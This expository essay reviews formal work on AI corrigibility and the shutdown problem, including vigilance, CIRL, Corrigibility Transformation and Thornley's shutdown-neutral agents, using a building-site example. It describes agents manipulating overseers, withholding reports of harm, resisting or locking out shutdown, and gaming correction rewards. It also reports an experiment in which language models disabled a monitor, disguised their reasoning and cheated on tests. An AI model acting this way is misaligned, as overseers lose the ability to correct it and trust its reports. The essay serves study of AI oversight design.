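0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

The overseer is right to let it continue and so remains vigilant, but an overseer who knew when to stop the work would get 9. If cracks appear in 20% of weeks, letting the work continue is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4

A vigilant overseer would now have to stop the work every week and get 0, compared with 8 for one who knew about the cracks. An overseer who believed cracks were rare would let the work continue and lose 4 a week on average. This overseer isn't vigilant, because Carey and Everitt's definition uses the agent's actual policy, not the overseer's beliefs about it. A vigilant overseer must therefore know how the agent behaves on average, even when they can't check a particular week.

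Without vigilance, neither proposition's guarantee holds. The agent may obey every order and still do harm on average, as in the flattering chatbot example. The average harm depends on how often the overseer fails to order a needed shutdown and how bad each failure is. If the overseer fails 1% of the time and each failure is 50 units worse than shutting down, the average falls by 0.5. An obedient and cautious agent is then worth at least −0.5 on average, which might be an acceptable risk.

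### Why rare lapses matter

That calculation requires knowing how bad a lapse would be. Carey and Everitt also ask what happens if the overseer's wishes change. They take up Alexander Turner's suggestion that people want corrigible agents because such agents don't get in people's way, whatever people turn out to want. Turner called this property non-obstruction, and Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it.

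Carey and Everitt define non-obstruction for a set of possible changes. Each change gives the overseer a new utility function and may also change when they order a shutdown. A policy is non-obstructive if, after every change in the set,

E[U] ≥ E[U with shutdown]

If a change made the overseer stop paying attention, even a good agent might fail this test. Carey and Everitt therefore focus on changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that an overseer who was vigilant in a situation before the change is still vigilant in it afterwards. They prove (Theorem 14) that a policy is non-obstructive under all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

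One half of the proof shows that, after any of the changes, the policy still does at least as well as shutting down every time. Obedience doesn't depend on what the overseer wants, and the changes preserve vigilance by definition, so the same argument applies as for why an instructable agent does no harm on average.

For the other half, Carey and Everitt show that any lapse can be arbitrarily harmful. If the overseer sometimes fails to order a needed shutdown, they assign a very low utility to continuing in those cases. If the agent would disobey in some situation, they suppose that the overseer orders a shutdown there and suffers badly when the agent ignores it.

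Suppose an agent would disobey in one situation out of a thousand and is worth 1 in all the others. If the overseer comes to need a shutdown in that one situation, and continuing there costs 2,000, the agent's average value is

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 2,000 = −1.001

Shutting down every time would be worth 0. Making the lapse ten times rarer wouldn't help if it cost ten times as much.

An agent can also do what people want today without leaving them in control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. It ends exactly the conversations users want to end, so its average value to them is 1/2, the same as that of an honest and obedient chatbot. But if users came to care only about being obeyed, its value would be −1, less than the 0 they would get if it ended every conversation.

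Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, because it only compares letting the agent continue with shutting it down. Suppose an agent has taken over a power grid, so that shutting it down would cause 100 units of harm and letting it continue would cause 50. The agent satisfies non-obstruction despite the harm.

Theorem 14 is a worst-case result. Its proof uses hypothetical changes in people's wishes, chosen to make a particular lapse harmful, and real wishes may never change in that way. If the possible losses have a limit, rare lapses cause limited harm, but designers who may be wrong about what people want can't be sure what the limit is. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short of certain vigilance, and they leave the question of what would be close enough to future work.

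The theorem also shows that full instructability gives causal indifference an advantage. If both its conditions hold, the agent is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. A utility-indifferent agent that meets all four of its conditions may still obstruct people. For example, the chatbot that would ignore happy users becomes an obstruction when a happy user has to leave to catch a train.

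### Do later designs avoid the assumption?

Carey's 2024 thesis restates both guarantees and Theorem 14 with new numbers but the same conditions. Carey writes that we still need a theory of how to ensure vigilance, and in particular how to give an AI system a reason to tell its overseer everything they need to know. A causal diagram alone can't establish vigilance, because vigilance depends on how strongly the agent's behaviour affects the overseer's judgement.

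*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* replaces the single objective with five. From highest weight to lowest, they reward waiting for the overseer's decision, keeping the off switch as likely to work as before, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. In a one-step game, the best policy provably meets the first, second, third and fifth formal requirements. Another theorem covers games with several steps and agents that create other agents, but it only puts an upper limit on the chance of a violation.

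The proof that this agent also benefits people still assumes vigilance and caution. The paper shows that an agent can meet those four formal requirements and do harm, or violate one of the first three and do good. The truthfulness objective prevents some deception, but it gives the agent a score of 1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise, so an agent that sends no messages scores 1. It would penalise the false report of a fire risk but not silence about the neighbour's cracked walls.

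The design in *Corrigibility Transformation* lets the agent freely refuse an order. It rewards each action with what the agent would expect to achieve if it refused all orders during that action, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent gains nothing by using resources to prevent an order that it could simply refuse, and the bonus makes it accept. It would not build the arm that presses the button on tails, because refusing an order doesn't change how the coin lands.

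But the agent chooses its other actions as if it were going to refuse, so it would still write the convenient software that ignores a press. An extension penalizes creating agents that don't accept correction, but the designers must know which actions create such agents. The paper also warns that an agent may prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect, so the proposal still needs to assume vigilance.

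An experiment in the same paper tested the idea on three language models. The models were given programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and were warned that they would be shut down if a monitor caught them planning to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the modified goal, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated in about 92% of cases. The monitor caught almost all of this cheating, but had to detect it without the models' help.

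## What would give an agent a reason to maintain its own oversight?

The guarantees for both indifference designs assume that the overseer orders shutdown whenever it is needed. Several other designs try to ensure this, or at least to keep the shutdown button working. Two faults on the building site test these designs. The wire between the button and the agent has corroded, and the digging has caused cracks in a neighbour's walls that only the agent has noticed. Mending the wire or reporting the cracks lowers the agent's ordinary utility by 1. A causally indifferent agent mends the wire if the causal cut comes before the wire, but it never reports the cracks.

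The table shows what five other designs would do. The answers follow from the definitions of the designs, not from experiments.

| Design | Mends the wire? | Reports the cracks? |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained optimisation | Yes | Only if the overseer would otherwise have to stop the work or would make a mistake |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Yes, if it is unsure what the overseer wants | Yes, if it is unsure what the overseer wants |
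| *Core Safety Values* | No | No |
| *Corrigibility Transformation* | No | No |
| Thornley's design | Only if designers train it to separately | No |

Only the first two designs can give the agent a reason to report the cracks, and both do so by referring to what the overseer really wants.

### Making vigilance a rule

Carey and Everitt propose their own design, constrained optimisation. The agent discards every policy that fails any part of their behavioural standard (obedience, vigilance and caution), then follows the remaining policy with the highest ordinary utility. According to Proposition 19, if at least one policy satisfies all three constraints, the agent will be fully shutdown instructable, so it will do no harm on average. The proof is immediate because the constraints repeat the definition of full shutdown instructability. Unlike the propositions on indifference, Proposition 19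 doesn't require the assumption that an agent with no motive to influence the shutdown order will leave its overseer vigilant.

The agent mends the wire no matter what it must give up, because it can't obey orders otherwise. Whether it reports the cracks depends on how common they are. In the earlier example, a week's work is worth 10 to the overseer, or −60 if the digging cracks the walls, and stopping is worth 0. Suppose the agent's ordinary utility is 10 for every week it works, whether or not the walls crack.

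If cracks appear in 20% of weeks, a vigilant overseer who can't find out about them has to stop the work every week, which leaves the agent with 0. If the agent reports them, it works in the other 80% of weeks and gets 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 on average, so it reports them. If cracks appear in only 10% of weeks, an uninformed overseer is right to let the work continue. The agent then gets 10 a week by staying silent and an average of 8.9 by reporting, so it stays silent. The rule allows this because it only requires the overseer to act correctly on whatever information they have.

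The main objection is that vigilance and caution both refer to the overseer's true utility, which the designers don't know. Carey and Everitt accept that a method that needs this utility as an input would not be a satisfactory solution.

They reply that designers can approximate vigilance and caution without full knowledge of human values. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the overseer, or designers could train the agent to explain the consequences of its plans. Indifference methods could remove some reasons for lying, and tools for inspecting the agent's internal workings could detect lies. For caution, designers could penalise large or irreversible effects. The definitions of vigilance and caution would then show what these methods have to achieve.

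This is a good defence of the definitions, but Proposition 19 doesn't cover an agent that satisfies only an approximation of them. Suppose the designers count an overseer as vigilant if the overseer can answer ten questions about the daily log. The agent will look for the policy with the highest ordinary utility that lets the overseer answer the questions, and the log may still leave out the cracks.

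### An agent that needs the overseer's answer

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the design in Carey's game, the agent learns the overseer's utility and tries to maximise it, so it treats an order to stop as evidence that continuing would be bad. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such an agent has an incentive to follow a person who gives the best possible instructions.

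The same reasoning can make the agent want an informed overseer. Suppose it has noticed the cracks but doesn't know whether the overseer cares about the neighbour. It thinks there is a 50% chance that they do, in which case continuing is worth −60. Otherwise continuing is worth 10. Its options are worth:

continue without asking: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 60 = −25

stop without asking: 0

report the cracks and do as the overseer says: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4

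The agent reports the cracks. If the wire that would carry the overseer's answer has corroded, the agent mends it too, because reporting and mending together are still worth 3. It also gains nothing by misleading the overseer, since a mistaken order would lower the utility it is trying to maximise. People would want an agent to have this reason for maintaining oversight.

The reason depends on the agent's uncertainty, though. With these figures, asking is better than continuing in silence only if the agent puts the chance that the overseer cares about the neighbour above about 1.7%. An agent that puts it at 1% says nothing, even if the overseer does care. An agent that puts it at zero will also ignore an order to stop, because no evidence can raise its estimate. A wrong starting belief therefore removes the agent's motive to inform the overseer when the overseer most needs to know. The sign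 error in Carey's game had a similar effect, because it made the system confident in a plan that would harm the person.

An overseer who makes mistakes can also remove the motive. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the overseer cares at 2%. If the overseer never made a mistake, reporting would be worth 8.8 and continuing in silence 8.6, so the agent would report. Now suppose the overseer gives the wrong instruction 20% of the time. The chance of an order to stop is

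0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.212

but only about 7.5% of these orders come from an overseer who cares about the neighbour. Continuing after an order is therefore worth about 4.7 by the agent's figures, and stopping is worth 0. The agent would ignore the order, so it has no reason to send a report or mend the wire.

If the agent's figures are right, ignoring the order is better for the overseer on average. But the agent can't tell whether the overseer has made a mistake or its own figures are wrong, and people want a shutdown button for the second case.

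Giving the person more information, or the agent less, can also make the agent less willing to wait for the person's decision, because waiting itself conveys information. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* cites this result for a game in which the person and the agent each see only part of the situation.

Carey and Everitt show that a CIRL agent stops whenever it should, which they call shutdown alignment, under certain conditions. The agent must know the overseer's values by the time it decides whether to stop, though it may have learned them from the order. It must also know what the overseer has seen and be able to control its own shutdown, and the overseer must never order a shutdown that isn't needed. Carey and Everitt distinguish shutdown alignment from obedience because a shutdown-aligned agent may do what the overseer wants instead of what they say. Once such an agent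 has learned the overseer's values, it has nothing more to gain from keeping the overseer informed. That is harmless if it has learned the right values, but if it hasn't, the overseer may not find out.

### A penalty for changing the switch

Aran Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values* is the only one of the five with an explicit term for access to the off switch. It is the second of the design's five ranked objectives:

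switch term = −|P(switch works) before the action − P(switch works) after it|

The switch works if ordering the agent to shut down while it is waiting leads to shutdown. Cutting a wire scores −0.75 if it lowers the chance that the switch works from 95% to 20%.

However, because of the vertical bars, the term penalizes any change, including an improvement. If the wire has already corroded and works only 20% of the time, restoring it to 95% also scores −0.75, so the agent has a reason not to mend it. It does have a reason to protect a wire that still works. If rain would reduce the wire's reliability from 95% to 90%, and the agent's prediction takes the rain into account, covering the wire scores 0 and leaving it exposed scores −0.05. The term rewards the agent for keeping the switch in its current condition, good or bad. Theorem 1 likewise guarantees that the best policy leaves the predicted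 chance of a successful shutdown unchanged.

Designers could penalise only reductions, which would remove the penalty for repairs but still give the agent no reason to make them. If they rewarded improvements, the agent would have a reason to repair the switch, but also to keep improving it.

The theorem for several rounds protects the switch less directly. It limits the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The limit covers damage to the switch only if the designers penalise the switch's irreversible loss, which the proofs don't require.

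Nayebi also models the gradual loss of oversight as a meter that runs from 0 (full control) to 1 (no control). Each action raises the meter by an amount the designers choose, plus random noise. The amount can be zero but not negative, so no action restores lost control on average. The theorem's limit on the chance of losing control is also weak. Over ten rounds, even if the agent commits none of the listed failures, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of losing almost all control is at most about 95%, though the real chance could be far lower.

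### Agents that disregard the order or its timing

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* gives an agent a new goal, with a bonus for accepting orders but none for making sure they arrive. Theorem 3.1 shows that, if the original goal doesn't include its own preservation, the new goal gives the agent no reason to prevent orders that come through official channels. It also shows that the agent performs as well as it would have with the original goal until the first order arrives.

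In one experiment, agents had to cross two tiles in a simulated grid to reach a target. Each tile shut the agent down 90% of the time unless the agent first pressed a button that disabled the tile. One tile represented an official shutdown order and the other an unofficial one. The experimenters trained each kind of agent 64 times. With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted an official shutdown in 89% of the final tests, close to the 90% maximum. Agents that had no way of refusing an official order went out of their way to disable its tile in 63% of tests.

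The intended behaviour in this experiment included disabling the unofficial tile. That would be useful if an intruder were trying to stop the agent. But on the building site, the same design would give the agent a reason to lock the power switch by the gate unless the designers had made it an official channel.

The agent also has no reason to mend the wire, because it values its work as if it were going to refuse every order, and mending the wire would lower that value by 1. If the copper in the wire were worth something to the project, the agent would take it. Hudson points out that the design gives an agent no reason to avoid blocking orders when blocking them doesn't lower that value, so people must make sure that interfering with the equipment always lowers it at least a little. People therefore remain responsible for both the wire and the report about the cracks, unless the original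 goal already gives the agent a reason to look after them.

Thornley's 2025 design makes the agent neutral about when it shuts down. The agent has preferences only between runs that last the same time before shutdown. It may prefer a short run in which it earns 3 to a short run in which it earns 2, but it has no preference between a short run and a long one, however much it earns in either. Thornley calls such agents POST-agents, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

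In Thornley's main example, an agent that leaves its overseers alone makes one paperclip if it shuts down early and three if it shuts down late. If it resists, it makes none if it shuts down early and two if it shuts down late, but the chance of a late shutdown rises from 10% to 90%. Resisting raises the average number of paperclips from 1.2 to 1.8, so an ordinary agent resists. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each shutdown time, and it leaves its overseers alone because doing so makes one more paperclip in either case. Under some further conditions, a neutral agent acts as if it could not affect the probability of a shutdown at any moment.

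Such an agent won't use resources to block the button or to mend the wire, because either action would change only when it shuts down. It may also block the button by accident, for example by building a factory on top of it, so Thornley proposes providing several independent means of shutdown. The agent can also be reckless. If it can earn 1 honestly or 2 by theft, it will steal even if theft makes an early shutdown almost certain. It would not use resources to hide the theft merely to delay a shutdown, so overseers might find out more easily, but it has no reason to tell them.

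Hudson objects that this kind of agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown order as if it were guaranteed. The agent judges long runs only by what would happen in them, however unlikely they are. It can therefore put effort into plans that are useful only if a shutdown order fails.

To train the agent, designers run it repeatedly in the same setting, erase its memory between runs, and reduce its reward when it chooses a run length it has chosen before. Since it can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing at random between short and long runs. Thornley and co-authors reported in 2025 that this worked for simple agents in simulated grids. Thorstad writes that Cullen and colleagues (2026) then trained agents that came close to the best possible scores for both usefulness and neutrality. The usefulness score measures how well an agent does in runs of a given length,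 and the neutrality score measures how evenly it chooses between lengths. Neither measures whether it would repair a broken shutdown button. Thorstad also argues that designs made for the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that designers need better evidence that AI systems resist shutdown before they accept this loss.

### Wanting to keep the safeguard, or to use it

Two other proposals give the agent a stronger interest in its own shutdown mechanism. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, adds a safety layer that counteracts a utility-maximising agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. Holtman finds that the agent also acquires an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, which goes further than utility indifference. But the layer makes the agent accept corrections, and protecting it doesn't ensure that people know when to send one. Holtman's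 proofs also cover only non-hostile environments. In a hostile one, an attacker may be strong enough to break the safety features, and how an agent should behave afterwards is still an open problem.

In 2024, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed a shutdown-seeking AI, whose only final goal is its own shutdown. People make shutdown depend on its finishing a useful task. If the wire is the only route to shutdown, this agent has a stronger reason to keep the wire working than any of the others do. But with access to the wire, it could send the signal itself and skip the task, so its designers have to keep it away from the wire even though it has a strong reason to repair it. It might also behave alarmingly so that people shut it down early, and it would then have a reason to tell them about real faults or invent false ones.

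### The case against paying for oversight

An agent may neglect its oversight if it gains nothing by maintaining it. A reward for maintaining it would give the agent a reason to do so, but the shutdown paper by Soares and colleagues gives the main reasons for caution. The agent may satisfy the wording of a rule but not its purpose, as in their example of a penalty for deception. It may use all its resources to check that it can still shut down. A reward large enough to make the agent value a shutdown can also make it cause one.

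Constrained optimisation is open to the first problem even with a perfect definition of vigilance. Take the case in which cracks appear in 20% of weeks and the agent gets 7.8 a week by reporting them. Suppose that, for a cost of 1 a week, it can dig a little more carefully and reduce the rate to 14%. Letting the work continue is then worth

0.86 × 10 − 0.14 × 60 = 0.2

to an uninformed overseer, who is therefore right to do so. The agent now gets 9 a week without reporting anything, so it prefers this plan. It satisfies every constraint, but the overseer gets 0.2 a week instead of the 8.6 they could get if they knew when to stop the work.

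Thornley's design offers a partial answer for repairs. Suppose designers train an agent to want to repair its shutdown button, but the agent is fully satisfied once it has connected nine of the ten necessary wires. An agent that prefers to keep running has a strong reason to leave out the tenth, which a neutral agent lacks. The training is therefore more likely to have the intended effect on a neutral agent, provided a real repair takes no more work than a fake one. If the tenth wire takes extra work, the neutral agent will leave it out too. CIRL gives a fuller answer, because the agent values a repair or a report only for how it helps the overseer. But this answer fails if the agent is wrong about what the overseer wants.

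A rule that demands certainty can lead an agent to use unlimited resources on checks. In the earlier example, the machinery had a 10% chance of ignoring a press, and each check halved that chance. Repeated halving never reaches zero, so an agent that had to be certain would never finish checking. If the designers allowed a 1% chance of failure, the agent would stop after four checks. Certainty is even harder to reach with subagents, because Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checking a limited number of future steps is feasible, so a rule about subagents needs a limit on how far ahead to check as well as a tolerance for failure.

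A tolerance limits how much the agent puts into maintaining the machinery, but it also lets the agent make the machinery less reliable, up to that tolerance. If a shortcut gains the agent 0.1 and raises the chance of failure from 0.6% to 0.9%, the agent takes it because the risk is still within the tolerance. A finite penalty, as in causal indifference, makes the agent weigh every increase in risk against what it gains. CIRL also has a natural limit. In the example with a 50% chance that the overseer cares about the neighbour, the agent would give up at most 5 for the overseer's answer. *Core Safety Values* penalises improvements to the switch, which prevents the agent from improving it endlessly but also discourages repairs.

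The third danger is that the agent starts managing its overseers again. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an agent could meet their standard by manipulating a person into being vigilant, as long as it did enough good to make up for the harm. On the building site, the agent might frighten an inattentive overseer into stopping the work at the slightest doubt, if that took less effort than keeping a proper log.

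An experiment in *Corrigibility Transformation* shows how a reward for accepting correction can have a similar effect. Agents earned a reward for every fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. If they picked unripe fruit under supervision, they usually received a correction that would make them pick only ripe fruit from then on. Agents that also earned a large reward for each correction often passed over ripe fruit next to them and went to pick unripe fruit under supervision in order to be corrected.

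Hudson's transformed agent earns its bonus for being willing to accept an order, whether or not one comes, so the bonus gives it no reason to cause or prevent one. Thornley's neutral agent has no preference about when an order comes, so a separate reward for repairs need not give it such a reason either. Both approaches can work for maintaining oversight equipment, since staff can test whether a wire carries a signal and designers can limit the reward for repairing it.

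Rewarding an agent for keeping its overseer informed is harder. If the agent gets 5 points for each accident it reports and loses 1 point for making the report, it gains 4 points by reporting a trivial accident, or by causing an accident and reporting it. If the designers instead reward it for how much the overseer knows, it gains by controlling what the overseer reads and how they spend their time. To reward only useful reports, the designers have to specify which facts would change a good overseer's decision, and that again depends on what the overseer really wants.
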